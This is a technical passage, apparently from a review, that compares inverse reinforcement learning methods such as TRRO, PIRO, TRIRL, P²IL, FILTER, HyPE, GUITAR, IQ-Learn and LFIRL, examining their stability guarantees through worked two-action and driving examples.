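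The true likelihood $\ell(\theta)$ subtracts $V_\theta(s_0)$, the most reward plus entropy that any policy can collect, so this surrogate is never below it. The two have the same value and slope at the current reward, but they differ more as the reward moves away from that point. In the two-action example, starting from a reward gap of zero, the surrogate rises by 0.3 for every unit added to the gap, without limit, whereas the true likelihood peaks at a gap of $\ln 4$.

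To avoid trusting the surrogate too far from the current reward, Chen and colleagues subtract a penalty. Let $d$ be the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of actions and $R$ a limit on the size of any reward. Their Theorem 3 states that

$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - C\,d, \qquad C = \frac{2|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{(5-\gamma)|\mathcal{A}|R + (2+\gamma-\gamma^2)|\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

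TRRO chooses the reward that maximises the right-hand side, trains the policy to optimality on it, and repeats. At the current reward, $d$ is zero and the bound equals the true likelihood, so the maximum of the bound is at least the current likelihood. The likelihood of the new reward is at least that maximum, so the likelihood never falls as long as every policy is exactly soft-optimal. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first formal guarantee of stability in IRL.

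### The guaranteed update does not move

With two actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, $C$ is about 111,000. If no reward changes by more than $d$, the expert's return and the old policy's return each change by at most $d/(1-\gamma) = 10d$. The surrogate therefore rises by at most $20d$, while the penalty is about $111{,}000d$. Any change to the reward lowers the penalised objective, so the objective is highest at the reward the learner already has.

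The same thing happens with any other numbers, because $C$ is always larger than $2/(1-\gamma)$, the most that the surrogate can gain per unit of change. The first term of $C$ alone is larger than that. The corollary guarantees that each likelihood is at least as high as the last, which is true even if the reward never changes. In a footnote, Chen and colleagues recognise that the objective may have a local maximum at the current reward. They say that the learner then needs a wider search, but do not discuss it further. But this maximum is global, so a wider search would not find anything better.

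The problem is that the penalty grows in proportion to $d$, as the gain does, so whichever has the larger coefficient is larger at every distance. In TRPO's theory, the penalty grows with the square of a small change in the policy, so the gain always exceeds the penalty when the step is short enough.

A squared penalty is also possible for rewards. The surrogate's error is the amount by which the old policy falls short of the soft-optimal policy under the new reward. This shortfall equals the discounted sum, along the old policy's runs, of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies. The KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi'$ is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi')$ over actions drawn from $\pi$, and it is zero only if the two agree. Since the soft-optimal Q-values move by at most $d/(1-\gamma)$, the divergence in any state is at most $d^2/2(1-\gamma)^2$. Adding this up over a run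 gives

$$\ell(\theta) \ge \ell_{\text{old}}(\theta) - \frac{d^2}{2(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

This bound is tighter than Theorem 3 for all rewards within the limit $R$, so the theorem is true but too loose to be useful. With a discount factor of 0.9, the new penalty is $500d^2$. If the surrogate gains the full 20 per unit of change, the best change is 0.02, and the likelihood is guaranteed to rise by at least 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best change is 0.0002 and the guaranteed gain is 0.02, so long horizons still require small steps, but no longer steps of zero.

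The two-action example has only one decision, so the penalty is $d^2/2$. Raising the reward of A by $\theta/2$ and lowering that of B by the same amount opens a gap of $\theta$, with $d = \theta/2$. The learner then maximises $0.3\theta - \theta^2/8$, which gives a gap of 1.2. The first gradient step of size 4 in the earlier run produced the same gap. This gap raises the log-likelihood from −0.69 to −0.50, almost its maximum.

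### PIRO replaces the constant with a thermostat

Chen and colleagues knew that $C$ was too large for practical use. When they tried the theoretical value on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the learner's final score was 19.1. With an adaptive penalty kept between 0.001 and 10, the score was 313.6. The learner with the theoretical constant still made some progress, which exact maximisation would have prevented. A gradient method only approximates the maximum, and its first step starts at a point where the penalty has no effect, so the learner can move a little before the penalty strongly restricts it.

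The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces $C$ with an adjustable coefficient $\mu$. It also replaces the largest change with the root of the summed squared changes over a sample of expert and learner state-action pairs. It trains the policy for only $k$ rounds of soft actor-critic before taking $n$ gradient steps on the penalised surrogate.

After each round, PIRO compares the measured change with a target, which is 0.5 in the published settings. It raises $\mu$ by half if the change exceeds 0.75 and lowers it by a third if the change is below 0.33. This regulates the size of the reward update, but it carries no guarantee, because $\mu$ is far below $C$ and the policy is not exactly optimal.

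The automatic adjustment of $\mu$ may have no effect in the reported tests. The paper's settings for all nine simulated control tasks list $k = n = 1$, so each round has a single reward step. That step starts at the old reward, where the measured change is zero and the penalty is at its minimum, so the penalty does not influence the step's direction, whatever the value of $\mu$. Taken literally, these settings produce the ordinary likelihood gradient and the same schedule as ML-IRL. Chen and colleagues note that PIRO reduces to the general single-loop method when $k = n = 1$ and $\mu = 0$, but with one reward step, $\mu$ need not be zero. They also found that varying the target and the two adjustment factors made little difference to performance. An inactive penalty would explain this, but so would a penalty that is robust to those settings.

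The support for PIRO is therefore mostly its scores, which a later section covers. The remaining theoretical argument is that a small enough gradient step raises the likelihood if the policy is close to optimal, and this applies equally to ML-IRL. Showing that the penalty itself helps would require running PIRO with several reward steps per round, both with and without the penalty.

### Shrinking the reward step to fit the policy

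TRIRL, by Diwan and colleagues, deals with the lag between reward and policy differently. The learner proposes a large change to the reward and trains the policy on the changed reward, with a KL limit on how far the policy may move. It then computes the smaller reward change for which this policy is exactly optimal, and keeps that change instead.

Let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_i$ be the occupancy measures of the expert and of the policy in round $i$, and let $D_i = \log(\rho_E/\rho_i)$. The proposed reward is

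$$\tilde r = r_i + \alpha\,(\beta D_i - r_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is the reward step and $\beta$ sets how much matching the expert counts relative to entropy. As $\beta$ grows, the solution approaches that of maximum-entropy IRL. The change applies to the reward of each state-action pair directly, not to the parameters of a network.

The policy then maximises $\tilde r$ plus entropy, subject to a limit on its average KL divergence from $\pi_i$. A limit like this has a multiplier $\eta$, the price per unit of divergence that would produce the same policy without a hard limit. It is zero if the policy stays inside the limit anyway, and it grows the harder the policy pushes against it. For a given $\eta$, the policy maximises

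$$H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde r] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi - \log \pi_i],$$

with all terms summed over the run and discounted.

The term $-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\pi]$ is just $\eta$ more units of entropy. Dividing everything by $1+\eta$ leaves one unit of entropy and a new reward,

$$\frac{1}{1+\eta}\,\tilde r + \frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\log \pi_i.$$

A policy that is optimal within the limit is also soft-optimal for this mixed reward when there is no limit (Lemma 3.1 in the paper).

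Theorem 3.2 removes the awkward $\log \pi_i$. Because $\pi_i$ is soft-optimal for $r_i$, its log-probability is $r_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')] - V_i(s)$. Over a whole run the $V_i$ terms cancel except at the start, as they did in the likelihood, so they cannot affect which policy is best. Putting $r_i$ in place of $\log \pi_i$ gives

$$r_{i+1} = \frac{\tilde r + \eta\, r_i}{1+\eta} = r_i + \frac{\alpha}{1+\eta}\,(\beta D_i - r_i).$$

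This has the same form as the proposed reward, but with a step of $\alpha/(1+\eta)$ instead of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\eta = 4$, the corrected step is 0.1.

To illustrate the correction with the two-action example, suppose $\beta = 5$, the reward gap is zero and the policy picks A half the time. The gap in $D_i$ between A and B is $\ln 4$, so the target reward gap is $5 \ln 4 = 6.93$, and a step of 0.5 proposes a gap of 3.47. A policy trained fully on that gap would pick A 97% of the time. A KL limit of 0.057 stops it at 67%, and the limit's multiplier is 4. The corrected step of 0.1 sets the reward gap to 0.69, or $\ln 2$, for which the soft-optimal policy picks A the same 67% of the time.

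If the learner instead kept the full step of 0.5 and trained the policy to optimality every round, the gap would go from 0 to 3.47, then to −3.47, then to 10.4, and so on outwards. With the corrected step it goes to 0.69, 0.97 and 1.08, and settles at 1.16, where the policy picks A 76% of the time. (The remaining distance from 80% is due to the small $\beta$. With $\beta = 100$ the policy would settle at 79.8%.)

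After each round, the policy matches the reward, so the learner measures the next correction on the behaviour that reward produces. The nested loop retrains the policy completely to achieve this, while TRIRL only searches near the previous policy. Like Renard and colleagues' algorithm, TRIRL starts with a reward of zero and a uniformly random policy, which already match.

### What can still go wrong in TRIRL

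Theorem 3.2 keeps the reward and the policy matched, but it does not show that the new pair is better than the old one. Diwan and colleagues prove separately that the reward update never points against the gradient of the dual problem, because its inner product with that gradient is a sum of two KL divergences. The update is therefore an ascent direction, so a short enough step improves the fit, though the proof does not establish how short the step must be.

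In the example with $\beta = 5$, the pair converges only if the corrected step is below one third. Near the solution, the proposed policy change can fit within the KL limit. The multiplier is then zero, so the full step of 0.5 applies and the reward gap lands on the other side of the solution, twice as far away as before. Once these jumps are large enough, the KL limit restricts them again, so the pair stays near the solution but does not improve in every round. The KL limits in the paper's experiments were at most 0.005. In the two-action example, that would let the probability of A move by about four percentage points per round near the solution, so the overshooting would do little harm.

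A more serious gap between theory and practice is that $D_i$ has to be estimated. Nobody can compute the two occupancy measures exactly for a robot, so the learner uses the log-odds of a GAIL-style classifier instead. The algebra of Theorem 3.2 holds for any function in place of $D_i$, so even with a poor classifier the policy still matches its reward, but both may move in the wrong direction.

This is most likely near the solution, where the true ratio is close to one and the inner product is close to zero. Suppose the learner picks A 78% of the time and the expert 80%, but the expert picked A in only 75% of the recordings. Using the true ratio would raise the reward of A, while using the classifier's estimate would lower it.

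With few demonstrations, errors can also be large far from the solution. Diwan and colleagues argue that their method, unlike GAIL, always benefits from a highly accurate classifier. Their argument is convincing if the classifier knows the expert's true distribution, but after three recorded drives, a classifier can score well by treating every unrecorded street as not the expert's. If it gives such a street a 0.0001 probability of being the expert's, the log-odds are −9.2. With $\beta = 200$, near the low end of the range that worked best in their tests, the target reward for that street is about −1,840, even though the driver may not have needed to use it. Small steps only delay the effect of such a target.

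The theorem also assumes a single multiplier, but the version of TRIRL that did best in most tests enforces the limit separately in every state and applies the largest multiplier to all of them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1 in one state but 4 elsewhere. Taken alone, the policy's change in that state corresponds to a reward step of 0.25, but the reward there moves by only 0.1, so the two changes no longer match exactly. A simpler version that uses a fixed penalty instead of a limit follows the theory more closely, but its multiplier is hard to choose because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards.

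TRIRL also approximates the reward to limit storage. Each reward is a mixture of the newest classifier and the previous reward, so it depends on every classifier trained so far. TRIRL keeps the latest 80 to 120 classifiers and summarises the older ones in a fitted network. Diwan and colleagues expect errors in that network to matter little because its weight decays exponentially, but the rate of decay depends on the corrected step. With a corrected step of 0.1, the network's weight after 100 rounds is 0.003%. In the fixed-penalty version, the multiplier starts between 60 and 100. At 60, with $\alpha = 0.5$, the corrected step is 0.008 and the weight after 100 rounds is still 44%.

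The clearest evidence for the theory comes from a small grid world where Diwan and colleagues could compute the ratios exactly. The divergence from the expert fell steadily, and TRIRL recovered the expert's policy.

### Choosing the reward with the next policy in mind

An older method, from *Proximal Point Imitation Learning* (Viano, Kamoutsi and colleagues, 2022), also limits how far the policy moves, but it solves the whole problem in every round instead of updating the reward in steps. It uses the proximal-point method, a classical optimisation technique that adds a penalty for moving away from the last solution. The algorithm, P²IL, penalises two KL-type distances, one between successive policies and one between their feature totals.

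The penalised best response of the policy has a closed form. The new policy is the old one reweighted by the exponential of its Q-values, $\pi_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{k-1}(a \mid s)\,e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}$, where $\alpha$ is now the policy's step size. (The paper uses costs, so its exponent has a minus sign.) The learner can substitute this response into the objective before choosing the reward, which leaves a single concave function to maximise over the reward weights and Q-values together. The learner thus chooses the reward for the policy that the round will produce, while in GAIL and ML-IRL it chooses the reward for a policy that already exists.

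This foresight ends the worst cycle in the two-action example, in which the reward gap jumped between −3 and 3 forever. If the gap can again take any value in that range, there is no entropy bonus, and both of P²IL's step sizes are 0.5, then for a single decision each round adds a quarter of the gap to the policy's log-odds of picking A. The policy starts at even odds. The learner first chooses a gap of 3, which raises the policy's probability of picking A to 68%. Another gap of 3 would push it past 80%, so the learner chooses 2.55, which brings it to exactly 80%. After that, the learner chooses a gap of zero and the policy stays at 80%.

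If the learner solves each round exactly, its largest imitation gap under any reward in the allowed class, measured against the recorded demonstrations, can never grow. Keeping the old policy incurs no penalty, so the new policy must do at least as well. Viano and colleagues also prove that after $K$ rounds solved exactly, this gap is of order $1/K$ for a learner that draws one of its $K$ policies at random for each run, apart from the error due to having few demonstrations.

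The theorem allows for errors in the choice of reward and Q-values, but its constants are large. It assumes that every policy the method produces explores all the features to some minimum degree. With ten features, this minimum can be at most 0.1. At that value, with a discount factor of 0.9 and both step sizes equal to 1, an error of $e$ in every round adds about $86\sqrt{e}$ to the bound on the gap. The largest possible gap is 1, so keeping this addition below 0.1 requires $e$ to be about one in a million. To reach a gap of $\varepsilon$ from samples, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^5$ environment interactions. This result also assumes that the transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Imitation Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs without exploration assumptions* (2024) later dropped the exploration requirement.

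The table compares the three designs as their theorems describe them.

| Method | What each round limits | What must be exact | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRRO | The largest change in any reward | The policy, trained fully every round | The likelihood never falls, but the reward never moves |
| TRIRL | The policy's KL divergence from the last policy | The policy within the limit, and the occupancy ratio | The policy is optimal for the corrected reward, and the fit improves if the step is short enough |
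| P²IL | Changes in the policy and its feature totals | The policy update; errors in the reward and Q-values enter the bound | The average gap shrinks as $1/K$, apart from those errors and sampling error |

P²IL's policy update is exact only when the learner can list the actions. For simulated robots with continuous actions, Viano and colleagues approximated the update with soft actor-critic, and their analysis does not cover this approximation.

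Unlike TRIRL, P²IL can also end with a reward that is no use for training a new policy. In the two-action example, its final reward gap is zero, so training a new policy on that reward would not favor A. A zero gap is unavoidable when the expert mixes actions and the objective has no entropy bonus, as in the five-round cycle. The reward can be more informative when the expert follows an optimal policy. On a small grid, Viano and colleagues recovered a reward that still produced an optimal policy after they changed what the actions did. They do not expect such transfer to work in general, and they leave a proof that the recovered reward is near-optimal to future work.

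## Making the policy search cheaper, or removing it

Small reward steps and trust regions make joint updates steadier, but the learner still has to search for a policy, and that search uses nearly all of the environment interactions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) proves that the standard algorithms can need on the order of $|\mathcal{A}|^T$ interactions, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions and $T$ is the number of decisions per run (the horizon). For example, in a city without loops, where every junction offers two turns and every drive passes 20 junctions, a drive can end in $2^{20}$ places, about a million. If each candidate reward puts 1 on a single end point and 0 everywhere else, a learner without a map can find that point only by driving there, so in the worst case it has to try nearly all the end points.

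The next reward update can move the reward of 1 to another end point and start a new search. A learner that remembered the map could skip the later searches, but not the first. *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that any adversarial method, which includes single-loop methods, may have to solve a hard exploration problem at least once. The convergence proofs for single-loop methods avoid this problem by assumption. Zeng and colleagues assume exact Q-values, and Renard and colleagues use a simulator that starts runs from every state-action pair, of which this city has about two million.

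The standard algorithms use the demonstrations to update the reward but not to search for a policy, even though each demonstration records a good route.

### Starting from the expert's states

Swamy and colleagues start the learner's runs at states that the expert visited. In the 20-junction city, the learner begins at the expert's last junction, tries both turns, and keeps the better one. It then does the same at the expert's 19th junction, and so on back to the start. This takes 40 short runs instead of a million. The learner may miss a reward at an end point the expert never reached, but the expert would have missed it too.

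One version of the method learns a separate policy for each step in this way. Another learns a single policy and starts each run at a random step of a demonstration. Per round, both need at most on the order of

$$\log\!\Big(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}\Big)\,\frac{T^3|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, $\varepsilon$ is the training error and $\delta$ the probability of failure. Going from 20 junctions to 40 multiplies $T^3$ by 8, while the number of end points grows a millionfold.

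The drawback is compounding error. The imitation gap can reach $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average training error, and Swamy and colleagues give an example in which it does. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and in 10% of runs the learner makes a mistake on the first step that loses it one point at every step afterwards. It loses about 10 points per run on average. If training runs begin at the true start, the average error per step is 0.1. If they begin at random steps of a demonstration, only one run in 100 includes the first step, and the average error is 0.001. The policy is equally bad in both cases, but the true loss is $T$ times the first error and $T^2$ times the second.

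Behaviour cloning has the same quadratic worst case and needs no interactions. Starting from expert states is still better on many tasks, because the learner sees the consequences of its own later mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, the expert drives in the middle of three lanes, and only the bottom lane carries a penalty. If the learner's policy sometimes drifts down a lane on the second step, cloning still copies the expert's first move and stays in the middle. A learner that runs its own policy from the expert's states learns that moving up a lane first is safer.

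FILTER, the paper's practical method, starts each run at an expert state with probability $\alpha$ and at the true start otherwise. The imitation gap is at most the smaller of $\bar\varepsilon T^2$ and $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}T$, where $\bar\varepsilon_{\text{RL}}$ is the error measured from the true start. This bound only combines the two separate ones. It does not show that training on a mixture makes either error small, and Swamy and colleagues explain that it is difficult to prove more.

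In tests with 25 demonstrations, FILTER found good policies with fewer interactions than a strengthened version of GAIL on four of five simulated tasks. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 worked best for walking robots, and an $\alpha$ of 1 for mazes, where exploration is harder. The method needs a simulator that can start in any recorded state, which rules out training directly on a real car or in a household.

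### Asking only to match the expert

Ren and colleagues remove the need for such a simulator by relaxing the goal of the policy search. In the nested loop, the policy has to be optimal for each reward, but they show that it only has to score as well as the expert on average over the rounds.

Write $J(\pi,r)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, and let $\bar\pi$ be a learner that draws one of its $K$ policies at random for each run. Then

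$$J(\pi_E,r^*) - J(\bar\pi,r^*) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J(\pi_E,r_k) - J(\pi_k,r_k)\big] + \delta_K.$$

The last term, $\delta_K$, is the average regret of the reward updates. It measures how much better a single reward, chosen in hindsight, would have separated the expert from the learner's policies than the rewards actually used. If the true reward is among the candidates, the learner's shortfall under it cannot exceed the shortfall under that best single reward, which gives the inequality. Ordinary gradient steps on the reward shrink $\delta_K$ towards zero. The remaining term is the policies' average shortfall relative to the expert, which doesn't depend on the best possible policy for each reward.

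Requiring the learner only to match the expert, rather than find an optimal policy, can also make training steadier. In an example adapted from the paper, there are four routes to the station, and the expert always takes route 1. Every candidate reward gives route 1 a value of 1 and one of the other routes a value of 2. Each reward update picks the candidate under which the expert most outscores the latest policy. If an optimal policy takes route 2, the next update moves the value of 2 to route 3, the policy switches to route 3, and the reward and policy keep changing without settling. A learner that only has to match the expert can take route 1 in every round. It then scores the same as the expert under every candidate, so the updates have nothing to correct.

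The theorem allows this stability but does not guarantee it, because a policy that seeks the bonus also scores at least as well as the expert on the current reward and so meets the weaker requirement. In practice, the training data keep the policy near the expert. HyPE, the first of the paper's two algorithms, fits its Q-function to a mixture of the learner's runs and the demonstrations, so the learner trains on examples of high-reward behaviour before it can produce any. The second, HyPER, fits a model of the environment to the same mixture and searches for a policy inside that model, where runs can start from any expert state.

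HyPE's guarantee still requires many steps of policy search, as well as strong assumptions about the environment and the class of Q-functions. After $M$ search steps in each round, the policy's part of the error is of order $T^2/\sqrt{M}$, so reducing it to order $T$ takes about $T^2$ search steps. For a task of length $T = 1{,}000$, that is about a million search steps per reward update, ignoring constants.

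In experiments on simulated walking tasks with occasional random actions, both algorithms reached expert performance with fewer interactions than FILTER or standard IRL. HyPER used only 150,000 interactions, while the others had a million. But each learner had 64 demonstrations, far more than the handful a robotics laboratory might collect.

In a large maze, FILTER and the other earlier interactive methods scored zero. HyPE did better but did not match behaviour cloning, while HyPER beat it. When HyPE could also start from expert states, it reached cloning's level, but HyPER did so with about a tenth of the interactions. Ren and colleagues note in a footnote that FILTER's strongest published maze results also relied on training on mixed data, a detail missing from the 2023 paper. Those results therefore can't be credited to starting from expert states alone.

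### When the learner cannot copy the expert

These guarantees assume that the learner has access to a policy identical to the expert's. A robot with shorter legs than its teacher does not, nor does a car that cannot recognise a police officer's hand signals. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) shows that efficient IRL is impossible in general when this assumption fails.

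Their lower bound comes from work by Jia and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning. For any horizon $T$, there are tasks with two actions, about $2^T$ states and a set of $2^T$ candidate policies that excludes the expert's. Any algorithm needs on the order of $2^T$ queries to the environment or the expert to find a policy within 1/4 of the best. This holds even if the learner can start in any state, knows the true reward, and can ask the expert for the exact value of any action. IRL gives the learner less information. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a method that needs only a moderate number of demonstrations, so a shortage of them is not the cause. But their method has to compare every pair of candidate policies, which is impossible for neural networks.

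They escape the lower bound with a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. The advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ is how much more return the learner gets under reward $r$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. The completeness error is

$$\epsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi,\,r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim E}\big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big),$$

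where $s \sim E$ means a state that the expert visits. The first term is the best improvement available if the learner could choose any action in each state. The second is the best improvement that one of its actual policies can make. The learner does not have to reproduce the expert's actions, only to find actions that score about as well.

Suppose two junctions look identical to the learner's camera, and the expert visits both equally often. The learner earns 1 point for turning left at the first or right at the second, and nothing for any other turn. If it could choose separately at each junction, it would earn 1 point per visit. Because it has to use the same policy at both, it averages half a point, so the completeness error for this reward is 0.5. The error would be zero if the learner could tell every state apart and choose any action in each.

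Their algorithm, GUITAR, also starts runs from recorded states. After $K$ rounds, the imitation gap is at most

$$T\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\varepsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{K}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the policy search. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call a task approximately complete if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays bounded as the horizon grows. Rewards in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed $T$, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is well below 1. The middle term has the same quadratic growth as in FILTER. The learner can offset it by making $\varepsilon$ about $T$ times smaller, which takes roughly $T^2$ times as many interactions if the count grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Compounding error thus becomes a polynomial cost instead of an exponential one.

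The condition is sufficient. *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, an earlier draft by Espinosa Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, notes that nobody knows whether the condition's counterpart in ordinary reinforcement learning is necessary. The condition also doesn't measure whether the learner can recover from a mistake, so it doesn't account for the risk in tasks where one mistake ends the run.

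Expert states can be poor starting points for a learner that can't reach them by itself, so GUITAR can also start from states in other recordings. When a barrier blocked the expert's path through a maze, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the task. But its extra recordings came from the best policy the learner could execute, which is what the search is supposed to find.

### One function for both reward and policy

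Another group of methods avoids training two separate models. *SQIL* (2019) uses a fixed reward instead of learning one. It gives every expert step a reward of 1 and every step of the learner's own runs a reward of 0, then applies ordinary Q-learning. *SQIL* interprets this as a regularised form of behaviour cloning and reports results competitive with GAIL's.

SQIL's rewards are constant, but the average reward of a state-action pair changes as the learner improves. If half of the training steps come from the demonstrations and half from the current policy, this average equals the output of GAIL's optimal discriminator. SQIL therefore avoids the problems of training a discriminator but, like GAIL, leaves no reward from which a new policy could learn the expert's preferences.

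Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, do recover a reward. Soft value iteration computes Q-values from a reward, and IQ-Learn uses the same equation in reverse:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')],$$

where $V$ is the same log of summed exponentials as before. Any Q-function therefore defines both a reward and that reward's soft-optimal policy, so the policy cannot lag behind. The learner needs only to maximise one objective,

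$$\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_Q(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\,r_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\Big)\Big] - V(s_0),$$

where $\alpha$ now controls a penalty on large rewards. Garg and colleagues prove that their objective is concave in $Q$, which turns the min-max game into a search for a single peak.

Without the penalty, IQ-Learn's objective is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, which behaviour cloning also maximises, apart from the discounting. ML-IRL maximises it too, but when its reward is simple, such as a weighted sum of minutes and tolls, the expert's preferences carry over to unrecorded streets. An unrestricted Q-function lacks this structure, so IQ-Learn differs from cloning mainly in its penalty, which links the value of each step to the value of the next. The learner's own runs, when it has any, are used only to estimate $V(s_0)$.

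The penalty also partly determines the learned reward. In the two-action example, the likelihood fixes only the difference between the two rewards, which is $\ln 4$. Adding a very weak penalty gives rewards of 0.28 for A and −1.11 for B, because this pair has the smallest average square under the expert's choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that, in general, adding any bounded function of the state to $Q$ leaves the objective unchanged apart from the penalty. The choice among these versions of $Q$ therefore comes from penalizing large rewards, not from evidence about the expert.

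For continuous actions, the sum inside $V(s)$ becomes an integral that the learner cannot compute exactly. IQ-Learn then trains a separate policy with soft actor-critic and alternates between updating it and updating $Q$, which brings back part of the loop between reward learning and policy search. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) gives an offline method with a guarantee for any expert policy. It also runs in rounds and needs $2\log|\mathcal{A}|/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ of them to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, but none requires new interactions with the environment.

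### How dynamics enter a Q-function

Swamy and colleagues object that Q-functions are an indirect way to learn a reward. A Q-value includes everything that happens after an action, so the learner has to account for the environment's dynamics and then remove their effect. This is especially a problem when the demonstrations come from different conditions.

Suppose a turn has a reward of −1 in any weather. On a dry road, it leads to the station, which has a value of 0. On ice, the car slides into a ditch worth −10 half the time. The turn's Q-value is therefore −1 when dry and −6 on ice. A Q-function without weather as an input, fitted equally to both conditions, would settle near −3.5. Subtracting the expected value of the next state, which is 0 when dry and −5 on ice, then gives a reward of −3.5 on dry roads and +1.5 on ice, although the true reward is −1 in both. A method that represents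 the reward separately could use −1 in both conditions and account for the weather in the policy search.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and do not transfer easily. Ren and colleagues found that IQ-Learn did worse than behaviour cloning on some tasks with random disturbances, and suspect this was because it models the randomness implicitly. These problems matter less when transitions are fixed and deterministic. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) uses IQ-Learn to place components on computer chips, where each placement has exactly one result, so the learner can compute $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for the known next state without averaging over possible outcomes.

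### Recovering the reward in sequence

Other methods split the problem into separate fitting tasks that each run once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) reduces it to classification and regression. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* begins with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. The model learns from the demonstrations in which direction to adjust a noisy action to make it more typical of the expert.

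That direction is the gradient of $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ with respect to the action. For a soft-optimal expert, $\log\pi = Q - V$, and $V$ does not depend on the action, so $\log\pi$ and $Q$ have the same gradient. If the expert's steering angles at a bend follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, the gradient at 9 degrees is −1, so steering one degree further would lower $Q$ by about 1.

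The method, LFIRL, then has three stages:

1. Fit a Q-function whose gradients match those of the diffusion policy, and which scores each expert action slightly above nearby alternatives. Compute the corresponding $V$.
2. Estimate an offset for each state. Gradients show which actions are better within a state but not how good the state is, so a street near the station and one on the far side of the city can have identical gradients. LFIRL chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give finished runs a value of zero, then fits $V$ again.
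3. Compute $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$ for the recorded transitions and fit a reward network to the results.

Each stage uses the fixed output of the previous one, so the reward and policy cannot cycle. The paper reports that LFIRL trained two to three times as fast as the fastest competing method on every task tested: three mazes, a simulated kitchen, manipulating a pen with a robot hand, and pushing a T-shaped block.

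| Task | LFIRL, hours | Fastest competitor, hours | ML-IRL, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 | 9.76 |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 | 13.80 |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 | 13.33 |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 | 18.42 |
| Block pushing | 0.62 | 1.57 | 9.50 |
| Pen | 1.71 | 3.79 | 18.52 |

These times include training the diffusion policy. Loading an existing one raises the speed-up to between two and five times. LFIRL's rewards also had the highest average correlation with the true rewards, 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

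LFIRL speeds up only the reward learning. It does not output a policy trained on that reward, so scoring it on the mazes and the kitchen required running soft actor-critic afterwards. Getting a working robot from the recovered reward still takes one such policy search. LFIRL needs no new interactions during training, but it does need transitions collected beforehand by a simple reference policy, such as a random one.

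LFIRL also requires continuous actions, because a discrete choice, such as between a bridge and a tunnel, has no gradient. Even with continuous actions, if the expert sometimes steers hard left and sometimes hard right, the gradients near each angle do not show which the expert prefers. That information comes from noisier actions in between, where the diffusion model's gradient describes the noised actions instead of the expert's own. The offsets in the second stage partly reflect a preference for small rewards, as in IQ-Learn. With only half or a quarter of the demonstrations, performance fell, which the paper attributes to having fewer expert actions to fit $Q$ around.

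### Learning a reward without any policy

LFIRL still derives the reward from the assumption that the expert is soft-optimal. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes defining the reward without a policy. The paper argues that when a reward is learned alongside a policy, it depends on where that policy explored. If the policy never reaches part of the environment, no reward is learned for it, and a new policy may need a new reward. The paper calls the resulting loss of reusable safety work "Alignment Waste".

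One alternative is to train a model to score how closely a state resembles the expert's data. Training raises the average score of expert states and lowers that of negative examples, if there are any. A separate adjustable function turns scores into rewards, so people can change how strongly the reward responds to the score without retraining the model. Repeated rounds of automated attacks, human review and repairs then correct errors in the reward.

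The paper is a proposal with a toy example, in which the model wrongly extrapolates a high reward to one region. It therefore recommends auditing how well the data cover the environment, and acknowledges that without negative examples, states outside the expert's data are "only implicitly negative".

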